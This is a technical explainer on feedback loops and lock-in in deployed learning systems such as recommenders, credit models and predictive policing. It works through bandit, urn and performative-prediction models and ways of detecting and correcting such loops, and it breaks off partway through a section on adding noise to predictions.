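# Random perturbation and periodic retraining against lock-in in deployed learning systems

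## How a deployed system comes to train on data it has shaped

A deployed learning system is a machine-learning model in use whose later versions train on data its operator collected while earlier versions were in use. Examples include video recommenders, credit-scoring models and spam filters. Operators retrain because people and products change, and the cheapest fresh data are records of the system's own operation. Those records are a skewed sample. A video service, for example, records how people respond to the videos it shows them, but not how they would have responded to the rest of the catalogue. Each version's outputs therefore shape the next version's training data, and this cycle is called a feedback loop. Self-influenced data are training data whose selection, labels or content depend on the system's earlier outputs.

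Some feedback loops are harmless, and some even correct the model's errors. Lock-in occurs when an early mistake keeps out the data that would expose it, so that every retraining confirms the mistake. The usual remedies are to randomise a small share of the outputs, to add data that the system did not influence, and to retrain from scratch. Which of them helps depends on where in the loop the mistake is.

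### One turn of the cycle

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) consider a hypothetical app that plays one short video after another. Its recommender could follow a simple rule and play recent videos on the topic that the user most often watches to the end. They note that this rule has a weakness, because the user may like topics the app has never shown. Real recommenders are more elaborate, but the basic strategy is similar. A model predicts a score for each user, item and context, and the platform shows the items with the highest scores (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*).

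In each cycle, the operator deploys a version of the system, the system chooses videos, and the operator records viewers' responses, retrains the system on them and redeploys it. The system's outputs first enter the data when it chooses videos, because viewers can respond only to videos that play.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system built at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, records its training data. One queue receives users' actions, such as clicks and likes, and another receives features, the facts about the user and item that the model uses. A program matches actions to features using a unique key for each request, and each match becomes a training example. Some actions, such as purchases, arrive days late, so the program keeps unmatched features on disk. Even a good video produces no training example if the app doesn't show it, because there is no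 user action to match.

Retraining can follow within minutes. In Liu and colleagues' design, a training process uses examples as they arrive and sends updated parameters to the live model minutes apart, while a slower path stores the same examples for training in bulk. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports an online experiment in which the live recommender was updated every ten minutes, typically from events less than an hour old. YouTube's recommender, as Chen, Beutel and colleagues described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), received new data every several hours, and each delivery was a mix of data from several earlier recommenders. On the short-video platform in *Inherit4Rec* (2026), one day of traffic yields about 50 billion examples, each a response to a video the platform had shown.

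Before redeploying, a careful operator checks the new version against the old. *Trinity* (2026), a framework for recommending to users with little history, accepts a new version only if it ranks better overall and its ratio of actual to predicted clicks stays about as close to one as before. This protects the service from a day of noisy data, but it is a weaker guard against a feedback loop, because the test records may be responses to what earlier versions chose. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that when past decisions determine which cases enter the test sample, the evaluation is skewed too.

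### Three routes back into the data

The most familiar route is selective labels, where the system records outcomes only for the cases it acts on. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Pagan and colleagues also cite hiring, where an employer sees the skills only of the people it hired, and predictive policing, where police record crime mainly in the areas they patrol. For recommenders, *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the difficulty as counterfactual, because the logs alone do not show what users would have done if a different model had selected the recommendations. A system can also affect who appears in the data at all. Pagan and colleagues describe speech assistants that work poorly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them and so disappear from the training data.

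With performative effects, the outcome is recorded, but the prediction has changed it. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may grant the loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The record is accurate but misleading, because it describes what happened under the prediction rather than what would have happened without it. Pagan and colleagues simulated this in a recommender where showing an item raised the chance of a click by 20% and not showing it lowered the chance by the same amount. The model started without bias, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions had settled roughly 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale of interest from 0 to 1.

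A prediction can also change the person. De Pasquale and colleagues model a user's interest in a topic as a number x between 0 and 1, which each recommendation r pulls towards itself:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t)

The constant α sets the strength of the pull, and the recommender picks r = 1 when x is above 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise. With α set to 0.1 for illustration, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. The recommender's data now clearly show two very different tastes, but its own recommendations produced most of the difference. The model leaves out a lot, including that people also engage with things that enrage them, as De Pasquale and colleagues concede. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how real users behave.

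The remaining route is generated content that returns as training data. People publish text that a writing assistant drafted, the developer later gathers text from the web, and the next version trains partly on the previous version's output. Repeating this many times can lead to model collapse, in which the model loses rare content and variety. Video platforms are starting to develop the parts of a similar loop. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) describes a platform that generates personalised videos, adds them to a growing pool, and continuously trains its recommender on logs of user behaviour. The video generators train on material curated from high-quality videos, so they would train on generated videos only if the curators included them. A recommender can also affect its future data through human creators. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that recommendations may push video makers towards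 outrage and conspiracy, and the videos they make then become part of the catalogue.

One system can shape its data in all of these ways at once. A lender's decisions affect which repayments it sees and how likely borrowers are to repay. Pagan and colleagues add that the decisions also affect borrowers' later credit scores and who applies for loans.

### Lock-in

A system is in lock-in when retraining on its own data does not change it, even though a better state exists. A few unlucky records can cause this. Suppose the app's viewers would finish 50% of astronomy videos and 30% of cooking videos. The app has played 1,000 cooking videos, of which viewers finished 300, and only ten astronomy videos, of which viewers happened to finish just two. The model therefore estimates 30% for cooking and 20% for astronomy, so the app plays only cooking. The next log contains thousands more cooking records,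 which agree with the estimate, and no astronomy records. Retraining produces the same two estimates every week, and viewers finish 20 fewer videos per hundred played than they would if the app played astronomy.

A topic with a true finish rate of 50% will, by chance, get two or fewer finishes out of ten about 5.5% of the time, so among 1,000 equally good new topics, about 55 would be underrated as astronomy was. If the model overrates a topic, the app plays it, viewers skip it, and the estimate comes down. Only underestimates persist, which is why researchers who study bandit problems (choosing between options of unknown value) call this one-sided learning.

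Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe the same trap for a shopping assistant. The assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more, collects more of Amazon's pages, becomes better at using them, and eventually stops visiting other shops. The model and its data have then reached a fixed point, where training on the data the model produces gives the same model again. Jiang and colleagues note that a perfect model would also be at a fixed point. Proving lock-in therefore requires showing that a better state was available, as well as that the model has stopped changing.

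The support of the data is the set of cases and actions that have a non-zero chance of appearing in them. Astronomy has dropped out of the app's support, and more cooking records will not bring it back. Sometimes chance keeps cases in the support that would otherwise drop out. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that began with no useful information and recorded responses only to what it recommended. Its error soon disappeared for users with a strong interest in the item but stayed large for the less interested group. The error for that group eventually fell because noise in the user data occasionally led the system to recommend the item to someone it would otherwise have skipped.

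The propensity of an output is the probability with which the system chose it. An operator who records it at the time of choosing can correct for the skew later. Liu and colleagues make a similar correction for a distortion they introduce themselves. They drop many of the records in which the user did nothing, since these would swamp the rest, and then adjust the live model's predictions, which they can do because they know how much they dropped. The probability that a system chose a particular video is often unknown. Chen and colleagues wanted to log propensities at YouTube but could not, partly because many of the recommenders feeding the log were outside their control and partly because some always made the same choice in the same situation. They trained a model to estimate the probabilities instead. But if a video's true propensity is zero, there are no responses to reweight.

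Lock-in can be mistaken for ordinary drift, since both make a model perform worse than it should. In drift, the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis. Gilbert and colleagues also use the word for changes that the deployed system causes, but operators have good reason to keep the two apart, because the standard remedy for drift does not work against lock-in. That remedy is to retrain sooner on fresher data, which is why Liu and colleagues argue for updates as close to real time as possible. If a system never plays astronomy, however, even an update every ten minutes only confirms the error, because the new data still doesn't show how people would respond to astronomy.

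Not every loop leads to lock-in. If a navigation service forecasts a jam on the ring road and sends drivers elsewhere, the ring road stays clear and the day's records contradict the forecast. Pagan and colleagues also found a self-correcting case in their simulations. A recommender began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, but each new response improved its picture of the users, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. Self-correction need not be smooth. If the navigation service now predicts a clear ring road, all the drivers may return to it, and the forecasts can swing back and forth for a long time. The outcome depends roughly on how strongly the outputs move the data and in which direction.

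### The two places where the past is kept

A deployed learning system keeps its history in the recorded data and in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *GenPage* (2026) describes a system that builds homepages at Netflix. Retraining a large model from scratch every day would cost too much, so each day's version starts from the previous day's weights and trains on the newest data mixed with a sample of older data. At longer intervals, Netflix runs a large training pass over a broad window of history. *DIET* (2026) says that practical recommenders also start from earlier weights to limit cost.

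Clearing only the weights or only the logs leaves the other store intact. If the app's operator deletes every old record but starts the next version from the last one's weights, the low score for astronomy survives, and an app that still plays only the top-scoring topic will collect no new records that could correct it. If the operator instead discards the weights and trains from scratch on the old logs, the new version learns the same low score from the same ten videos. *Inherit4Rec* describes an experiment that shows how large such logs can be. For comparison with models that inherit weights, it trains a model from scratch on 25 days of traffic, or about 1.25 trillion examples at 50 billion a day. That model starts with fresh weights, but all its data are responses to videos that the platform had already decided to show.

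Gaps in the data can also carry over into the weights. To save memory, Liu and colleagues give no parameters of their own to users and items that occur only a few times, and delete the parameters of those that have been inactive for a set period. They observe that such entries contribute little to the model's quality. This is a sensible way to save memory, but in a feedback loop a video may be rare because earlier versions of the model did not show it.

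### What each remedy reaches

Control engineers met a version of this problem long before recommender systems existed. When a thermostat works well, the furnace runs more on cold days and the room stays at 20 °C, so a naive reading of the records would suggest that the furnace has no effect on the temperature. To measure the effect while the process keeps running, engineers add a small test signal, a known variation in the heating that is unrelated to the weather, and check how the room temperature responds.

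Randomising a share ε of a recommender's outputs applies the same idea. It gives passed-over videos a known probability of being shown, which counters selective labels and improves the data recorded from then on. It also lets the operator measure performative effects by comparing people who received different outputs by chance. Adding data that the system did not influence also improves the recorded data, and it is the remedy that addresses generated content, because it brings in material that no earlier version wrote or selected. Retraining from scratch clears the weights but closes none of the three routes by which the system shapes its data, so its value depends on what the new version learns from.

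## Working out whether a loop will correct itself or lock in

Three small mathematical models help predict whether a feedback loop will correct a model's errors or preserve them. The best-record chooser is a program that always chooses the option with the highest success rate so far, and sees outcomes only for the options it chooses. The urn represents a police force that patrols each area in proportion to the crimes its earlier patrols found there. In the stable-signal model, every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, but each prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

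The chooser and the urn can become permanently wrong, while the stable-signal model can recover even when its own predictions account for 90% of the outcome. These results are compatible because the models record different cases and calculate different things from them.

### The best-record chooser

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two options, which succeed 50% and 60% of the time. It tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher observed success rate. Researchers call this the greedy algorithm.

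The probability that the worse option succeeds on its first trial and the better one fails is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The observed success rates are then 100% for the worse option and 0% for the better one. The worse option will fail later, but its first success keeps its observed rate above zero. Even one success in 1,000 trials would leave it at 0.1%. The program therefore never tries the better option again. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) describe this as the classic example of greedy choice failing in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*.

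The full risk is higher than 20%. If both first trials fail and the program breaks ties by tossing a coin, it keeps trying both options until one succeeds, then stays with that one for good. The worse option succeeds first about 45% of the time, which brings the total risk to at least 29%. Some runs in which both first trials succeed also end on the worse option. A program stuck on the worse option gets ten fewer successes per hundred choices for as long as it runs.

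The program always settles on one option. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) contains a short proof for two options. If the program switched between them forever, it would keep trying both, and their observed rates would approach the true ones. It would then stop taking the worse option, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps switching. Once the program has settled, the record of the rejected option no longer changes. The program can therefore settle on our worse option only if the better one's observed rate stopped changing at 50% or below. Otherwise the worse option's rate, which approaches 50%, would eventually fall below it.

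More trials at the start make this less likely. After ten trials, the better option has a 17% chance of showing four successes or fewer. After 100 trials, its chance of showing 49 or fewer is below 2%. The probability of lock-in also depends on the worse option's early results and on later trials of both, so it will not exactly match these figures. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general proofs that greedy choice fails. According to a summary by Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, those proofs show that failure still has a substantial probability even when the program starts with many trials of each option, and that a modest amount of optimism about untried options does not prevent it.

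Someone who plans to use a service several times has a reason to try an unfamiliar option early on. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins studied customers who arrive one after another, see all earlier results and make a fixed number of choices each. These customers did explore for their own benefit, but failure still had a positive probability in every version of the two-option problem they analysed. The model is simplified, since its customers reason perfectly and incur a small penalty for each trial, but the result is still a reason for operators not to rely on users to explore.

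Greedy choice does work in some settings. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that it benefits from "free" exploration when many options are nearly as good as the best. If 50 options each succeed 60% of the time, at least one will almost certainly succeed on its first trial, and a program that gets stuck with that one does about as well as it would with the best. Greedy choice also does well when the cases are varied enough, because different users then lead the program to take different options without deliberate randomising. A recommender with thousands of similar items and very different users is therefore in less danger of lock-in than a lender with two policies.

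More sophisticated programs generalise from one option to another, but this can make them lock in for a different reason. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses "decoy" options, whose real results fit a false theory of the other options. If the early data happen to support that theory and the decoy keeps performing as predicted, the program chooses the decoy forever. Its records of the decoy are all accurate, so checking them for errors would not reveal the problem.

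### The urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the force draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

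The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at the area's true rate, that only these discoveries enter the record, and that the record contains only the number of crimes. Ensign and colleagues point out that the first assumption is generous, because real crime data are noisy and skewed by area.

Unlike the chooser, the urn always leaves some chance of visiting each area. But the number of crimes discovered depends on the number of visits as well as the crime rate. If the two areas are equally dangerous and the officer spends 90% of days in area A, the officer discovers nine times as many crimes there as in the other area. The force then keeps sending the officer to A 90% of the time.

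When the crime rates are equal, A's share of the balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share would almost certainly lie between about 58% and 65%, although the correct share is 50%. A large historical record thus keeps the split close to where it began, and years of patrols do not correct it.

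Now suppose that crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If B's share of the balls is x, the probability that the next added ball belongs to B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

With x at 50%, this is 52.4%, which is also B's correct share of patrols. But once 52.4% of the balls are B's, B receives more visits, and 54.8% of new balls are B's. Whatever the mix in the urn, B's share of the new balls is higher than its share of the balls already there. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the urn tends to 100%, so a difference of one percentage point in crime eventually sends almost every patrol to B.

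The runaway can take a very long time. On the urn's average path, A's count grows as B's count raised to the power 10/11. Starting from an even split, B's count would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before its share reached 90%, which would take longer than any police force will last. For two areas this similar, the immediate danger is therefore the influence of the starting record. The runaway is much faster if the crime rates are further apart. It is also faster if the system discards old records, because the urn then stays small and each new ball changes the mix more.

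Both conditions held in the simulation that Ensign and colleagues based on Oakland, California. They used historical incidents and estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac assembled for an earlier study. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The busier area should therefore have received 56.7% of patrols. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate a system that trains on recent data. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days each, the urn converged on sending 100% of patrols to the busier area. It did the same when a randomly chosen area with only seven starting balls replaced the second area, although the correct share was then 61%.

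This simulation shows that accurate policing records are not enough to prevent a runaway loop. If crimes that residents report also enter the record, the error is smaller but does not disappear. The simulation does not show how far any real police force has drifted.

### When predictions change the outcomes

In the chooser and the urn, decisions affect which outcomes are recorded but do not change the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory for performative effects, where the prediction changes the outcome.

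Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear when the operator deploys that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a record z. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data from the last deployment:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ(t))

A performatively stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. It fits the data it induces at least as well as any other model fits the same data.

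Stable points do not always exist. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the question of whether they exist to 1954 work on economic and election forecasts by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. They showed that if the outcome responds continuously to a published forecast, at least one forecast will come true when published. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, an unbroken line from one side to the other must cross the diagonal where the two are equal.

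A sudden jump in the response can remove the crossing. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo and colleagues also give a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity s is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. They measure the shift by how far one would have to move the records, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.
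- The smoothness L limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes.
- The curvature c is the least steepness with which the loss rises around its minimum. High curvature means that the data pin the model down firmly.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sL/c. If that ratio is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any start. With a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings remove over 99.9% of the distance. With a ratio of 0.9, ten retrainings may leave 35% of it. (Perdomo and colleagues write the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data and has nothing to do with a randomised share.)

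For each assumption of the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails without it. In one, the loss has no minimum curvature and retraining swings between −1 and 1 however weak the model's influence is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, also states that convergence is not guaranteed if any assumption fails. Deep neural networks generally violate the curvature assumption, so for most large recommenders the theorem shows which factors matter but cannot guarantee convergence. The result is weaker still for finite samples, where the ratio must be below one half and retraining reaches only the neighbourhood of the stable point.

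### The stable-signal model

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem covers models with limited influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks where retraining leads when that influence is strong. The answer depends on the stable signal, which is the part of the outcome that the model does not affect.

Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and prominence increases watch time. Let f(t) be the prediction of version t for some video, and let f∗ be the stable signal, such as the video's quality. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

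m = αf∗ + βf(t)

where α is the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. The operator trains the next version to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions. This penalty is a form of regularisation, and δ sets its strength. For a single video, the best prediction a is the one that minimises

(a − m)² + δa²

plus a term for random variation that a cannot affect. Setting the slope, 2(a − m) + 2δa, to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for m gives Hardt's update:

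f(t+1) = (αf∗ + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

A prediction stays the same after an update if it equals αf∗/(1 + δ − β). Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from that value by β/(1 + δ).

With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0, the watch time is 90% feedback and 10% signal. The limit is 0.1f∗/(1 − 0.9) = f∗, and the error shrinks by a tenth at each retraining. Suppose video A has a stable signal of 10 minutes and a starting prediction of 2 minutes, while video B has a stable signal of 6 minutes and a starting prediction of 8 minutes.

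| Retrainings | Prediction for A (signal 10) | Prediction for B (signal 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 22 | 9.2 | 6.2 |

The platform ranks A above B after nine retrainings and has removed 90% of the original error after 22. If viewers respond fully to each new version, those 22 retrainings take about three weeks at one a day, or five months at one a week.

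*Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that, since retraining converges fully only in the infinite limit, people stop when the updates fall below some threshold. Because convergence is slow in this example, the remaining error is always nine times the size of the last update, so a model can still be well off target when its updates have become small.

An operator may not have to wait, because Hardt shows that three consecutive versions are enough to calculate the feedback strength. A's first three predictions are 2, 2.8 and 3.52, so the changes are 0.8 and 0.72, and their ratio is 0.9, which is β. The signal's contribution is 2.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 1 minute, and the end point is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 minutes. With real data, noise would make these small differences harder to measure. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback changes between versions.

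Retraining recovers here because an inflated prediction raises watch time, but not by enough to make the prediction accurate. An inflated prediction of 8 minutes for B produces only 7.8 minutes of viewing, and the next version learns the lower figure.

#### Feedback of 1 or more

When β is exactly 1, predictions sustain themselves. Each retraining adds αf∗ to the prediction, so the prediction for A rises by a minute every time and never settles. When β is above 1, errors grow. With β = 1.2 and no penalty, a stable point exists at −0.5f∗, but retraining moves predictions away from it, and predictions at that point would rank the videos in reverse order.

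A penalty can restore convergence if δ is larger than β − 1. With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.4, each retraining cuts the error by about 14%, and the limit is 0.5f∗, so A settles at 5 minutes and B at 3. With δ = 2.4, each retraining cuts the error by about 65%, but the limits are only 0.45 and 0.27 minutes. Stronger regularisation gives faster convergence but smaller predictions. Both penalties preserve the correct ranking of A and B but give the wrong number of minutes. A platform can use such a model to order videos, but would have to rescale its predictions before using them to forecast watch time.

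The purpose of regularisation here is to weaken the loop, since a smaller prediction has less effect on the next round of outcomes. Regularisation is usually used to help a model generalise beyond its training data.

If only the ranking matters, the operator can instead normalise the predictions after each retraining, dividing them all by their overall size before deploying them. This preserves their proportions but stops them from growing without limit. Hardt measures the remaining error as the angle between the predictions and the stable signal, and proves that each retraining multiplies the tangent of half this angle by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 2, this factor is 0.952, so predictions that start at a right angle to the signal, and are therefore unrelated to it, come within 10 degrees after at most 50 retrainings. The result holds for positive feedback of any strength, unless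 the starting predictions are the exact opposite of the signal.

Feedback can also be negative, for example when a forecast of a clear road attracts traffic. Each retraining then overshoots in the opposite direction from the last. The swings shrink if β is between −1 and 0 and grow if it is below −1, though a large enough penalty will again make them shrink. Hardt's basic normalisation theorem does not cover negative feedback.

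#### Feedback that differs between cases

Hardt concludes that a platform whose clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality will eventually rank items by quality, provided the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also derives a result for feedback that varies in strength between items, but it doesn't guarantee this ranking.

Suppose the signal contributes 1 minute to video C's watch time and 0.8 minutes to video D's, so C is better. If prominence has a stronger effect on D, with β = 0.8 compared with 0.5 for C, then C's prediction settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes and D's at 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 minutes. The platform permanently ranks the worse video first, even though both videos keep appearing in the data and the loop has converged as the theory predicts.

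Prominence probably helps some videos more than others. A familiar title may draw viewers wherever it appears, while a short clip may depend almost entirely on its position. The optimistic result is therefore best read as a claim that retraining can undo a bad start. Determining whether the resulting ranking reflects quality requires evidence about how feedback varies.

### Why the results differ

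Whether a loop locks in can depend on which cases stay in the data's support, as videos A and B show. Suppose α and β stay at 0.1 and 0.9, but the platform now shows only the video with the higher prediction. It starts with B, whose prediction falls from 8 towards 6 and so never drops below A's prediction of 2. A has no viewers, so there is no average watch time to update its prediction, which stays at 2. The loop now locks in, even though the feedback is no stronger than before.

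Hardt's theorem rules this out by assuming that deployment can change how often each case appears, by any amount, but never removes a case altogether. The frequencies then drop out of the derivation, because the model estimates the outcome for each video separately. Showing B a million times gives the model more data about B but doesn't change its estimate for A.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the corresponding point about greedy choice. If the program saw the reward of every option in each round, including the ones it did not choose, it would be doing ordinary statistical learning on independent records. Its estimates would converge on the true rates, and an unlucky first trial would soon stop mattering.

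The urn needs a different explanation, because both areas always have some chance of a visit. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in each area, and over 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Both areas have the same 10% rate of discoveries per visit, but the urn doesn't record visits and uses the counts as if they were rates. Ensign and colleagues' correction offsets the difference in visits.

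| Model | Cases that keep appearing | What the model calculates | Where retraining leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-record chooser | Only the option with the best record | Average outcome per option | Sometimes to the worse option, permanently |
| Urn | Both areas, but unequally | Number of discoveries per area | To a random split if rates are equal, otherwise to one area |
| Stable-signal model | All of them | Average outcome per case | To the stable signal, up to scale, if feedback is uniform and under control |

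Retraining from scratch on the same record corrects neither the chooser nor the urn. The chooser is in the same position as the video app with its ten astronomy records, because a new model learns from the same single failure and again estimates 0% for the better option.

In the urn example, the record has 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. These counts could come from 900 visits to A and 100 to B with a crime rate of 10% in both, or from 500 visits to each with rates of 18% and 2%. No training procedure can distinguish the two cases from the counts alone. If the force had also recorded its visits, a new model could calculate the rates correctly, but the improvement would come from the visit data rather than from retraining from scratch.

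Another simulation by Ensign and colleagues supports this. They ran PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, on the Oakland data and trained it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Despite this frequent retraining on recent records, its predictions for the two busiest areas varied wildly across 300 one-year runs and did not converge on the correct shares.

Real systems often combine features of all three models. A recommender may estimate watch time case by case, as in Hardt's model, yet show only the top few items, as the chooser does. Strong feedback may fade over successive retrainings for the items it shows, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same for items it never shows.

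How often something appears in the data also matters. Hardt's main formulas assume unlimited data, so any non-zero chance of appearing is enough. For a model that updates on one record at a time, Hardt's proof also requires the data to keep a minimum amount of variation in every feature the model uses, whichever version is live. A video that the platform shows once a year has a non-zero chance of appearing, but correcting its score would take decades.

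### A stable point need not be a good one

Researchers disagree about whether stability is desirable. Perdomo and colleagues treat a stable point as a good equilibrium, because the model is optimal for the data it induces and the operator no longer has to keep retraining it as the data shift. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system meant to keep acquiring new abilities must avoid stable points, because it learns nothing beyond its current data once it reaches one. Both describe the same mathematical object, and which description fits a given system depends on what alternatives were available.

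A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a stable model can differ from what they call the performatively optimal model, the one with the lowest loss after deployment. Suppose a model predicts an outcome with probability 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for another. The true probabilities also depend on θ, and are 0.7 + 0.2θ for the first group and 0.3 − 0.2θ for the second. The stable model has θ = 0.25, because it predicts rates of 75% and 25% and exactly those rates occur.

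The performatively optimal model has θ = 0.33. It predicts 83% for the first group, where the outcome then occurs only 77% of the time. Its probabilities are less accurate than the stable model's, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. If the outcome were loan default, the optimal model would get its lower error partly by causing more defaults in the first group. A lower error is not always better for the people concerned, so an operator has to decide what "good" means before comparing two models.

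The gap can be far larger. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case where retraining converges on the worst model available. In a simple version, the model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes every record z equal to 0.8θ. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better. The convergence ratio is 0.8, so the condition for a unique stable point holds.

At θ = 1, the records equal 0.8 and the loss is −0.3. The best choice on those records is θ = 0.8, which appears to improve the loss to −0.32. But after deployment the records fall to 0.64 and the loss rises to −0.192, worse than the original −0.3. Each further retraining repeats the pattern and moves θ toward zero, where the loss is highest. An operator who accepted new versions only when they scored better on the latest records would have approved every step.

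Miller and colleagues chose this example to be extreme. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak and the loss is not very sensitive to the data. In this example, their bound on the distance between the two is too loose to rule anything out.

Falling error is not a reliable sign of progress either. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems whose predictions mix into their later training data, such as a house-price model that learns from purchases it recommended. It gives conditions under which the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes shrinks to zero, and others under which it spreads without limit. Experiments on two synthetic datasets agreed with the theory. In the shrinking case, the error may vanish because the outcomes have come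 to match the predictions, rather than because the model has learned about the world.

An operator can check whether a model is stable by training a new model on data collected under current conditions and seeing whether it does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that passing this check means only that the data do not refute the model. Finding out whether a better model exists is harder, because data collected under one model generally do not show how another would perform once deployed.

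## Testing a live system for a feedback loop

An operator who suspects a feedback loop may first check the model's accuracy on recent data. This check doesn't work if the system has influenced those data. The video app that stopped showing astronomy videos correctly predicts that viewers will finish 30% of cooking videos, so it scores well on last week's records. But those records include no astronomy videos, so the check misses the app's mistake about them.

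When a model's predictions influence the outcomes they predict, its accuracy can improve as the feedback loop strengthens. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a service that estimates house prices. Some users ignored the estimate, and the rest settled on a price near it. The service added each sale to its records, dropped the oldest one, and regularly retrained. It tested each new model on a quarter of the records, held out of training. When most users followed the estimates closely, the share of price variation that the model explained on these held-out records rose towards 100%. Holding records out did not prevent this, because earlier estimates had influenced those prices too.

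Accuracy can also fall or stay level. In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, errors grew when everyone used the predictions but deviated widely from them, and hardly changed when only 10% of users relied on the predictions.

Alarms that monitor a model's error have the same weakness. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested one called DDM on simulated loops, and it missed all of them. ADWIN, an alarm that looks for changes in the data instead, reliably caught all but the weakest loops when they paired it with a model driving the loop, but it can't distinguish a loop from a change in the outside world.

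### Warning signs in ordinary records

Some signs of a loop are visible without an experiment, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How a loop could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs become less varied | The system stops choosing options it underrates | Tastes have converged, for example during a World Cup |
| Fewer options have recent data | Rejected options drop out of the support | The system tried those options often and they really are worse |
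| Confidence rises, but results on outside data do not improve | The model treats the effects of its own outputs as new evidence | The outside data are too few or too old to show the improvement |
| A simple comparison model keeps getting more accurate | Outcomes are moving towards the predictions | The cases have become easier or the records cleaner |

Outside data are data whose collection and content the system did not influence. The last sign comes from Khritankov, who argues that a simple model should not keep improving on a problem that stays the same.

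One way to measure variety is to square each topic's share of the outputs, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Ten equally common topics give a score of 10. If one topic takes 91% of the outputs and the other nine take 1% each, the score is 1.2. The operator should also check how many trials each option had before it disappeared from recent data. An option dropped after 5,000 trials is probably worse, but one dropped after ten may just have been unlucky.

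All four signs are changes over time, so they miss a system that locked in before the operator started measuring, because its variety may be low but steady.

### Adding noise to the predictions

A more direct test is to change the predictions slightly at random and see whether later predictions change in response. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google developed this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). Their example is a search engine that predicts whether a page is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the engine features likely news pages more prominently, those pages get more clicks, which raises their next predictions.

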